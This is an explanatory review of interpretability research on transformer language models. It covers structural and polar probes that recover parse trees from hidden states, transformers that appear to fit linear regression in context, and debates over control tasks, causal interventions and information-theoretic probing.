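# Parse trees and in-context linear models inside transformer language models: what has been found and what it explains

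## What does it mean to find a parse tree or a linear model inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given the other words around them. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design introduced for machine translation in 2017. Training sets a transformer's millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes rules of grammar or statistical formulas into it. Researchers have nonetheless reported finding approximate parse trees, the diagrams linguists draw to show how the words of a sentence fit together, in models trained on text. They have also reported finding what looks like linear regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data, in transformers trained on small numerical problems.

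A transformer contains only long lists of numbers. Researchers find a tree or a linear model by analysing those numbers in a particular way, so what the finding means depends largely on how they did the analysis and which other explanations they could rule out.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, with information about the token's position mixed in. A stack of layers then processes the vectors, and each layer replaces every token's vector with a new one of the same length. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, so each token has one hidden state per layer.

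Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then reworks each position separately. Xiao and Zhu (2023), in *Introduction to Transformers*, describe the output of attention at position $i$ as a weighted sum over the sequence:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

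The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ (query, key and value) come from multiplying the hidden states by three learned matrices, and $\sqrt{d}$ is a fixed scaling factor. The fraction on the right, called a softmax, turns raw matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. A unit that does this computation is called an attention head. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and merges the results; GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. In a simple example from the philosopher Levinstein, a head at the word "in" can put weight on an earlier "keep", however far back it is, and so raise the probability that "mind" comes next.

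BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned by masked-word prediction, in which the model fills in words blanked out of a passage, using the words on both sides. The GPT models learned to predict the next word from the preceding ones alone. A word's hidden state can therefore depend on later words in BERT but not in a GPT model, where attention reaches only backwards.

### Two ways to draw a sentence

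Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet rust". A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on:

```
rust
└── keys
    ├── The
    └── to
        └── cabinet
            └── the
```

A constituency tree groups the same words into nested phrases:

```
sentence
├── noun phrase
│   ├── noun phrase: The keys
│   └── prepositional phrase
│       ├── to
│       └── noun phrase: the cabinet
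└── verb phrase: rust
```

Both drawings show that "keys" is the subject of "rust", although "cabinet" is right beside the verb. Tree distance measures this in the dependency tree as the number of links on the path between two words. The distance is 1 between "keys" and "rust", and 3 between "cabinet" and "rust". Hewitt's write-up of the parse-tree finding, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses a longer example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In that sentence, "chef" is at distance 1 from "was" and "store" is at distance 4, even though the sentence contains the string "the store was out of food".

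The tree depends partly on convention. Some annotation schemes attach "cabinet" directly to "keys" and make "to" depend on "cabinet", which would shorten the path between "cabinet" and "rust" to 2. So when somebody reports a parse tree in a model, they mean a close match to the trees of one scheme.

### Reading hidden states with a probe

Researchers usually interpret a language model's hidden states with a probe, a small model they train to predict a chosen property from those states. To probe for part of speech, for example, they take sentences in which people have marked every word as a noun, verb and so on, run them through the language model, and save the hidden states from one layer. They then train the probe, here a simple classifier, to predict each word's label from its hidden state, and test it on new sentences. The language model's weights stay frozen throughout. If the classifier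 does well on the new sentences, the hidden states carry information about part of speech.

The same method works when a probe outputs something more complex, such as a distance between two words or a list of numbers like the weights of a regression line.

A syntactic probe that works well looks a lot like a parser, a program that produces parse trees. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), the two differ mainly in purpose. A parser should score as high as possible, while a probe is meant to reveal what another model already encodes. Researchers usually keep probes small so that they can't work out much on their own. But a probe still learns from correct answers, which leaves some doubt about whether the structure came from the model or from the probe's training.

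### Learning from a prompt

The second finding concerns a different ability. A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, and a few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate this with French vocabulary: after "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model continues with "dog". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model gets better at a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay exactly as they were. (Some authors use the term more loosely, for any improvement in prediction as a passage gets longer.)

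We can't easily tell from the French example how much GPT-3 learned from the prompt. Its training text surely contained plenty of French and English, so the examples may only have indicated which familiar task to perform. Garg and colleagues therefore used numerical prompts. Each prompt lists inputs $x$ with their outputs $y$, all produced by one hidden rule, and ends with a new $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. In their basic setup, each $x$ is a list of 20 numbers and each prompt uses a new, randomly drawn rule, so the rule almost certainly did not appear in training.

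They trained a small transformer from scratch on such prompts, with no text. Each $x$ and each $y$ entered the model as a vector instead of as written digits.

The rule in the simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results: $f(x) = w^\top x$. Recovering $w$ from examples is linear regression. Least squares picks the weights whose predictions miss the examples by the smallest total squared error:

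$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2$$

Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavy the charge is:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \Big[\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2\Big]$$

Suppose each input is a single number, the examples are $1 \to 2.1$ and $2 \to 3.9$, and the new input is 3. Least squares divides the sum of the products $xy$, which is 9.9, by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 5. This gives a weight of 1.98 and a prediction of 5.94. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ divides by 6 instead, which gives a weight of 1.65 and a prediction of 4.95. Shrinking the weight towards zero in this way adds error when the examples are exact, but it can help when they are noisy and few.

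### The two findings

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found a linear transformation of BERT's hidden states that makes the squared distance between two words' vectors approximate their distance in the dependency tree. Connecting the closest words then roughly recovers the tree a human annotator would draw. They found the same for ELMo, an older network that is not a transformer.

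*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) found that transformers trained on noise-free regression prompts make nearly the same predictions as least squares. A probe could also recover the least-squares weights from the later hidden states, which suggests that the transformer fits an implicit linear model to the examples as it processes them.

The word "weights" has two meanings here. The transformer's own weights are fixed once training ends, but the weights of the implicit linear model would be encoded in the hidden states and would differ from prompt to prompt.

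The findings also come from very different networks. Hewitt and Manning examined models trained on ordinary text, while Akyürek and colleagues, like Garg and colleagues before them, used small transformers trained only on synthetic regression problems. Summaries can easily obscure this difference. In the MIT News article *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, Zewe (2023) first describes a study of how large language models like GPT-3 learn a new task from a few examples. Zewe explains only later that the researchers had trained their transformer specifically for in-context learning and could test large language models in future work.

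### Decodable, computed, used

Zewe's article also mixes claims of different strength. Akyürek describes recovering the regression weights from the hidden states, and the article adds that "the model simulates and trains a smaller version of itself". The recovery shows that the weights are decodable. Saying that the model trains something is a claim about how it computes them, and saying that it uses them to produce its output is a further claim. Discussions of parse trees conflate the same kinds of claims just as readily.

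Decodability is the easiest to test, because a probe's accuracy on unseen sentences is direct evidence of it. But that accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target, as word frequency does with part of speech. Probes for trees have a similar problem. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", three of the five links join adjacent words, so a "tree" that linked each word to the next would get most of them right. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as unclear whether the probes detect abstract syntax or rely on cues like these.

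Different procedures can produce the same structure, so finding the structure inside a model isn't enough to show how the model computed it. The least-squares weight of 1.98 above came from one division. Gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to shrink the error, can approach the same value. With a suitable step size, it goes through 0, 0.99, 1.485 and 1.7325, halving the remaining gap each time. Finding 1.98 in the last layer with a probe therefore doesn't show which procedure the model used. Finding the intermediate values in the right order in successive layers might. Researchers could also test the model on prompts for which the procedures give different answers.

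Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer's weights can be set so that it carries out a step of gradient descent, or a step of an exact method for ridge regression. The proof doesn't show whether training ever produces such weights, which has to be tested by experiment.

Intuition misleads most about whether a network uses the information it contains, I think because it feels natural to assume that the information must be there for something. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, traces the problem to the fact that researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and the model's own task plays no further part. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and outputs their sum. One hidden unit holds $i + j$, another holds $i + j + k$, and the last holds $k$. For the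 input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. The output comes from the middle unit alone, so the network still outputs 9 if we change the 5 to 500. Yet a probe would find $i + j$ with perfect accuracy, which could wrongly suggest that the network first adds two of the numbers and then the remaining one.

In trained networks, too, the information a probe can read from hidden states can differ from the information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the hidden states at the objects' positions, yet replacing those states with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a part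 of the network does nothing.

Testing whether a model uses the structure requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the hidden states and predicting how the output should change. For the parse tree, one could blank out the verb in "The keys to the cabinet rust" and shift the hidden states so that the gap is closest in the tree to "cabinet" instead of "keys". A model that relies on the tree for agreement should then give more probability to "rusts". For the linear model, changing the encoded weight from 1.98 to 3 should change the prediction for an input of 3 from 5.94 to 9.

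Such specific predictions are worth making because a vaguer effect is compatible with many accounts of what the edited part was doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that interventions can establish that a component matters without identifying its role. A null result is also hard to interpret. When researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss, so an edit with no visible effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the information.

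## How can a parse tree be read out of a model's activations?

Reading a parse tree out of hidden states requires a rule for turning numbers into links between words. Hewitt and Manning used the distance between each pair of words in the tree, which is enough to recover the whole tree because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

### The structural probe

Call the hidden state of the $i$-th word at some chosen layer $h_i$. (Where a word consists of several tokens, average their vectors.) The structural probe is a single matrix $B$, and its predicted distance between two words is

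$$\hat d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

In other words, subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply by $B$, and add up the squares of the numbers that come out. Training starts from a collection of sentences with hand-drawn trees and adjusts $B$ by gradient descent to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

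Here $d_T(i,j)$ is the true tree distance and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $|s|^2$, the number of word pairs in the sentence (counting both orders, and each word with itself), keeps long sentences from outweighing short ones.

The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. It also uses only two words' hidden states at a time, so if the distance between the words depends on a third word, that information must already be in those two hidden states. But an unrestricted $B$ for BERT-large has about a million adjustable entries, because each hidden state has 1,024 numbers.

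The next step is to turn the predicted distances into a tree, usually the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. As *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) notes, Prim's algorithm can build this tree. It starts at any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link from the tree so far to a word outside it.

### Four words in three dimensions

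Take "The cat chased mice". "Chased" is the root, "cat" and "mice" depend on it, and "The" depends on "cat". Suppose that after multiplication by $B$ the words have these positions:

- chased: (0, 0, 0)
- cat: (1, 0, 0)
- The: (1, 1, 0)
- mice: (0, 0, 1)

There are six pairs to check.

| Pair | Links between them | Difference | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, cat | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
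| cat, chased | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| chased, mice | 1 | (0, 0, −1) | 1 |
| The, chased | 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| cat, mice | 2 | (1, 0, −1) | 2 |
| The, mice | 3 | (1, 1, −1) | 3 |

All six match because each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Going from "The" to "mice" takes one step along each axis, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is 3. The ordinary distance is $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73.

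The same construction works for any tree, which is the reason for using squared distances. Ordinary distances would also work for this sentence, because its tree is a chain (The, cat, chased, mice) and four points in a row at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would match it. They fail for "The cat often chased mice", where "chased" has three neighbours, each at distance 1 from it and 2 from one another. With ordinary distances, "cat" and "mice" can only be 2 apart if they are on exactly opposite sides of "chased". "Often" would have to be opposite both of them, which would put "cat" and "mice" in the same place. With squared distances, "often" gets a fourth axis.

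Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it worked better in practice, and left open why it did. The geometry seems a good candidate explanation, but an exact fit requires one dimension per link, or 29 dimensions for a 30-word sentence. When they limited the number of dimensions that $B$ could output, accuracy stopped improving somewhere around 64 or 128, so the probe needs only a small fraction of the hidden state.

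If the probe misplaces "mice" at (0.6, 0, 0.8), the word is still at squared distance 1 from "chased", but its squared distance from "cat" falls from 2 to 0.8. Cat–mice is now the shortest link in the sentence, so the spanning tree includes it, along with The–cat. The tree then links "chased" to either "cat" or "mice", which tie at squared distance 1, but not to both, because that would close a loop. Either way, the tree contains two of the three true links.

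That fraction, 2/3, is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the true tree's links that the predicted tree contains. The UUAS can stay at 1 even when a predicted distance is wrong. If the distance between "cat" and "mice" had fallen only to 1.5, for example, the spanning tree would still have been correct. For this reason Hewitt and Manning also report a correlation that measures how well the predicted distances rank all the word pairs.

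### The scores from 2019

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. They compared BERT and ELMo with several baselines that contain useful information but shouldn't contain a parse.

| What the probe reads | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
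| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with surrounding words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| The same, after an untrained network layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

A UUAS of 82.5% means about three wrong links in a sentence of 20 words. Simply linking each word to the next gets half the links right, and a layer with random weights reaches nearly 60%, mostly by making simple changes to that chain. ELMo's first layer has the same capacity as the random layer but is trained, and it scores 17 points higher, which makes this the cleanest measure of what training adds. BERT-large scores 23 points above the random layer, but the table has no untrained BERT, so that gap mixes the effects of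 training and architecture.

The last column comes from a second probe, for depth. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root, and the probe is a matrix $B$ chosen so that the squared length $\lVert B h_i \rVert^2$ equals that depth. The squared lengths of the positions in the example above also happen to equal the depths: 0 for "chased", 1 for "cat" and "mice", and 2 for "The". Depth shows which word in a link is the dependent (the deeper one), which distance does not. The word with the smallest predicted depth should be the root, and for BERT-large's layer 16 it is in 90% of sentences. But ELMo's input vectors, which contain no context, give 54%, presumably because the root is usually a verb and knowing which words are verbs is often enough to find it.

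These scores don't show how much of the tree comes from the probe rather than the model. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* reports that probes are biased towards linking nearby words, and cites evidence that they do not generalize well to sentences of nonsense words.

### Angles for the kind of link

In "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", both nouns are one link away from the verb, so distances alone can't tell who chases whom. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction from one word's vector to the other's encodes the missing part. Their Polar Probe is again a single matrix $B$. It keeps the distance loss and adds a second one over pairs of links. Write $e$ for the difference between the hidden states of two linked words, and $e'$ for the same thing at another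 link, possibly in another sentence:

$$L_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e,e'} \big(\cos(Be, Be') - [\text{same type}]\big)^2$$

The sum runs over $N$ pairs of links, and the bracket is 1 if both links have the same type (both join a subject to its verb, say) and 0 otherwise. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Training therefore lines up the subject links and makes them perpendicular to the object links. To identify a new link's type, one compares its vector with the average direction of each type and takes the best match. If the vector lines up well with that direction but points the opposite way, the link runs the other way.

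The two losses can't both reach zero. In "The cat chased the mice", both links between an article and its noun have the same type, so the angular loss is lowest when they are parallel. The two articles then differ from their nouns by the same vector, which cancels when we subtract one article from the other. This leaves the articles as far apart as the nouns, at a squared distance of 2, although they are 4 links apart in the tree. The spanning tree is still correct, because linked words are at a squared distance of only 1. The compromise also has little effect in practice, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found about the same UUAS for the Polar Probe as for the structural probe on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

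To test the angles, they measured how often two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types, where 50% is chance. The Polar Probe scored 95%. The structural probe scored 74%, below the 80% they got from raw hidden states without any probe. They attribute the 80% to nouns, verbs and other word classes forming clusters, so that a link between an article and a noun already looks different from one between a noun and a verb. Some of the Polar Probe's 95% must also come from these clusters, although word class can't separate subjects from objects, which are usually both nouns linked to a verb. The Polar Probe stayed at 50% on a model with random weights, so it can't distinguish the types without a trained model.

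The strictest score, the labelled attachment score, counts a link only if its direction and type are also right. On a collection of English web text, BERT-large scored 70.2, Llama-2-7B 62.9 and Mistral-7B 60.6. BERT-large scored highest even though it is the oldest of the three and has 340 million parameters against the others' 7 billion. This may be mostly because Llama and Mistral are decoder models, which process text from left to right like GPT. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", only their vector for "rust" can reflect its link with "keys", whereas in BERT the vectors for both words can. But the models also differ in size, training text and objective, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

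### Curved spaces, attention heads, phrases and other languages

Researchers can also look for trees in geometries other than squared distance under a linear map. The Poincaré probe, which *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) describes, uses hyperbolic space, where the available space grows quickly with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. It reconstructs trees from BERT better than the original probe does, but this is hard to interpret because the probe's greater flexibility may account for some of the improvement. Hewitt and Manning assumed that a deep network would parse better than their matrix, but they wanted to test one specific claim about the hidden states.

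One can also look at attention weights instead of hidden states. A head that tracks direct objects would put most of its weight on "chased" when processing "mice". *Derivational Probing* (2025) cites Clark and colleagues (2019) and Vig and Belinkov (2019) for the finding that certain heads tend to match dependency relations. This method doesn't require training a matrix on parsed sentences. However, picking out the heads still requires annotated sentences, and among several hundred heads, some will match a relation by chance. The evidence also covers only some relations at a time, so a head for objects and another for articles are consistent with a full tree but don't show that the model has one.

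Constituency trees need a different method, because a noun phrase has no hidden state of its own. Distances between words can't produce the nodes above the words, as *Derivational Probing* acknowledges. But a probe can take the vectors of two words and predict something about the phrases that contain them. For example, "chased" and "mice" share a verb phrase, while "cat" and "chased" share only the sentence. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* proposes an improved way of probing two words together. Peters and colleagues (2018) had earlier tested how well constituency trees could be extracted from hidden states, but Hewitt and Manning thought the probe was complex enough that the results supported a less definite claim about how the model encodes the trees.

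Parse trees can be recovered from a model's activations in more than one language. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) applied the structural probe to multilingual BERT, a single model trained on text in many languages but not on parse trees. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), the same matrix recovered tree distances in all the languages they tested, so the model apparently uses a common set of directions for syntax. The annotation helped somewhat, because all the trees followed Universal Dependencies, a scheme that linguists designed to be consistent across languages. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* also reports that, in most languages, both BERT and ELMo matched this scheme better than a variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies.

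### Which layers, and in what order

UUAS peaks in the middle of the network or slightly later. The best layers are 7 of 12 in BERT-base and 15 or 16 of 24 in BERT-large. For the Polar Probe, the best layer is 16 of 32 in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of this literature, covers 56 studies that report where probes for syntax work best, most often in the middle layers. According to the review, most of them also found syntax in other layers, but more weakly.

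An experiment on newer decoder models is consistent with this pattern. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way of training Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with extra information about sentence structure. After this training, structural probes recovered more of the tree, but mainly in the lower and upper layers. Perhaps the middle layers already held most of what a linear probe can find.

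*Derivational Probing* goes further and asks which parts of the tree a probe can find first. In "The concert caused a major stir", some links are inside a phrase (The–concert, a–stir, major–stir), while others attach the phrases to the main verb (concert–caused, stir–caused). The method computes UUAS for each group at every layer and summarises the rise as an expected layer:

$$E[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell} \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

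$S(\ell)$ is the score at layer $\ell$. If it goes from 40 to 60 at layer 1, to 70 at layer 2 and no higher, the expected layer is $(1 \times 20 + 2 \times 10)/30$, or 1.33. So the number says where most of the improvement happened. (The probe at each layer reads a weighted average of that layer and all earlier ones, which keeps the score from dropping again later on.)

In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases had a lower expected layer than the links to the main verb, in all four sentence types tested. This order resembles bottom-up parsing, but links inside a phrase also tend to join nearby words, so BERT may be linking nearby words before distant ones, regardless of phrases. In GPT-2, both groups of links emerged at about the same depth. The results are limited to simple, single-clause sentences, and the reference trees came from an automatic parser.

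*Derivational Probing* also tries to connect the order to the models' mistakes, using sentences like "The senators behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base tended to get the verb form wrong when the links to the main verb emerged too early, and BERT-large when they emerged too late. The paper takes this as a sign that there is an optimal time for putting the sentence together. But the claim is based on only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, out of 1,000 sentences, and the pattern is opposite in the two models. A firm conclusion would require a harder test that produces many more failures.

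### Structure that the annotation doesn't mark

All these probes learn from one annotation scheme, so on the face of it they can only find what the scheme contains. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, found a way around this. They trained structural probes in the usual way on 13 decoder models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and then measured distances in sentences where the tree distance never changes:

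- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In every version, "him" or "he" is one link from "eat" or "ate" and two links from "what". If the probe's distances still differ between versions, the hidden states must differ in a way that the trees do not show.

Chen and Chin took their predictions from the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's later theory of grammar, which divides a sentence into phases, stretches of structure that close off once they are complete. In their analysis, "what" starts next to the verb "eat" and moves to the front, crossing one phase boundary in the "see" sentence, two in the "expect" sentence and three in the "think" sentence. They predicted that the distance between "what" and the lower subject would increase with the number of boundaries crossed. The distance between the lower subject and its verb, compared with "him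 eat", should be larger in "him to eat", where a boundary separates the two words, and smaller in "he ate", where a complete clause encloses both.

The reversal appeared in all 13 models, at most layers in each. Distances typically changed by 0.1 to 0.3, from baselines of about 2 to 3. Tree distance can't explain the reversal because it predicts no change, and the number of intervening words can explain the increase in "him to eat" but not the decrease in "he ate".

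A combination of mundane causes might still explain the result. "He ate" is the ordinary form of an English subject and verb and must have been common in the probe's training data, while "him eat" is rare. The probe may just detect the ordinary link with more confidence. Chen and Chin are aware that subject-verb agreement could be responsible. Their control used a single main verb ("What did she expect he ate?" against "What did she expect him to eat?") and gave the same ordering in all 13 models. This rules out the meaning of the main verb as the cause, but the two sentences still differ in the pronoun, the tense and the "to".

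Chen and Chin therefore added an intervention in which they ran a model on the "expect" sentence but replaced the hidden state at "expect" with the one at "think" from the matching sentence, and then did the reverse. They did not change the words whose distance they measured. Phase theory, as they apply it, predicts that the two distances should move in opposite directions. All four predicted shifts appeared in 8 of the 13 models, and 11 showed this opposite movement for at least one of the two swaps. Swapping in a verb of the same class produced no consistent shift. This is the best evidence in the study because no property of the visible words can explain it. The scoring was a little generous, however, because they looked at three neighbouring layers and counted the largest significant change. They also have no explanation for the models that failed.

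So the hidden states seem to encode what kind of clause the main verb introduces, which a Universal Dependencies tree does not record. It is less clear whether they encode phases. Phase theory describes which operations a grammar allows, and applying it to distances between vectors requires an extra assumption, as Chen and Chin acknowledge. In their account of "he ate", a boundary increases the distance between the words and a shared clause reduces it, but the theory gives no reason to expect the reduction to be larger. The intervention experiment also measured only the effect on later hidden states, not on the words the model predicts.

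### 337 papers

Graichen and colleagues started with 636 candidate articles and kept 337, dated up to July 2025, that test transformer language models' syntactic knowledge. Of these, 147 used probes and could be classified by outcome, and 85% of those reported recovering syntactic information from the model.

That figure counts studies and does not measure how accurate the recovered trees were. "Syntactic information" includes parts of speech and agreement as well as whole parse trees, and the classification is based on each study's own conclusions. The reported success rate was also about the same for every kind of syntax, even though the models' performance varies considerably between them. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) similarly found that, across 32 models, probe scores did not predict how well a model tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

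The evidence is also narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of the review's roughly 3,000 datapoints, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. English is the only language studied in 69% of the papers. The models people use most today are decoders, and the evidence for parse trees in them comes from far fewer studies, nearly all on English. Graichen and colleagues also warn that publication bias may have raised the 85% figure, since null results are harder to publish.

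## Is the tree in the model, or does the probe supply it?

A structural probe could score well by learning to parse and using the hidden states only to identify the words. It could also rely on word order or on meaning, such as which nouns are plausible subjects for a verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the whole input. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe can learn to label "walk" as a verb by memorising the word, regardless of its role in the sentence.

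### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn on its own by giving it a control task, which has nothing to do with grammar. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags from the same hidden states. Because the tags are random, the language model can't have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

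They built a similar control for dependency links. In the real task, the probe picks out the word that each word depends on. In the control, each vocabulary word gets one of three rules at random: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "cat" gets the last-word rule, it attaches to "mice" in "The cat chased mice" and to "day" in "The cat slept all day".

Hewitt and Liang got these results on ELMo's first layer:

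| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Links, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

A bilinear probe scores each pair of words by combining their hidden states through a single matrix. For tags, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the nonsense one. For links, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on arbitrary rules than on grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity for tags (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the nonsense one) to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, mostly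 didn't help.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised a lot, but not that it did. Memorising words one at a time can't solve the real link task, because "cat" depends on different words in different sentences. A comparison with an untrained network is more informative. The bilinear probe got 79.9% of the links right from a network with random weights, and 89.7% from ELMo's first layer in the same experiment. Its control accuracy was almost the same on both (about 84% and 83%), so easier memorising can't explain the 10-point gain from training.

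These figures don't apply to the structural probe. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* notes that control tasks work on single words, while reconstructing a tree involves the whole sentence. The random links above don't form a tree, so they give a structural probe no tree distances to learn. Researchers can still adapt control tasks to test for other shortcuts. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning instead of by word. Position seems the more likely shortcut for a tree probe, since linking every word to its neighbour already gets half the links right.

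A high score on the control task may also come partly from the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets tags out of a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the model contributes nothing when the labels are random. Hidden states that make words easy to tell apart do help with the control task.

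### An objection from information theory

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the hidden states encode linguistic structure, or whether the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no difference. They define what a hidden state $R$ tells us about a label $T$ as the mutual information

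$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once we know the hidden state. We can't compute the second term directly, but a probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is never below it. The more accurate the probe, the closer the estimate, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

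Two different sentences almost never give BERT exactly the same hidden states, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from them. Processing a sentence can't add information about its syntax, so the hidden states contain exactly as much of that information as the sentence itself, and a perfect probe would measure a property of English instead of BERT. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as it keeps sentences distinct, so mutual information can't measure what training adds.

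Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A control task tags "love" the same way every time, either as a noun or as a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult. The best solution is then a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, even though people also memorise when they learn words.

Their experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. It gave more about the type of each dependency link in all 11, but the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the total uncertainty. That total is 4.48 bits, of which fastText leaves 1.00 and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what fastText can't resolve. Most of the task is easy from the words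 alone ("the" is nearly always an article attached to a noun), and context helps with the rest. Neither figure measures how well the links can be found, because the probe was given each pair of linked words and only had to label the link.

In theory, BERT can't contain less information than fastText, but Pimentel and colleagues estimated that it contained less about parts of speech in six languages. They attribute this to the limited training data. They conclude that researchers should define how easy information is to extract, but they leave that work to others.

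Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, take up this point with an analogy. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the decrypted version, but decrypting it is useful work. BERT may do similar work on a sentence. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family of probes $\mathcal V$:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](T)\big]$$

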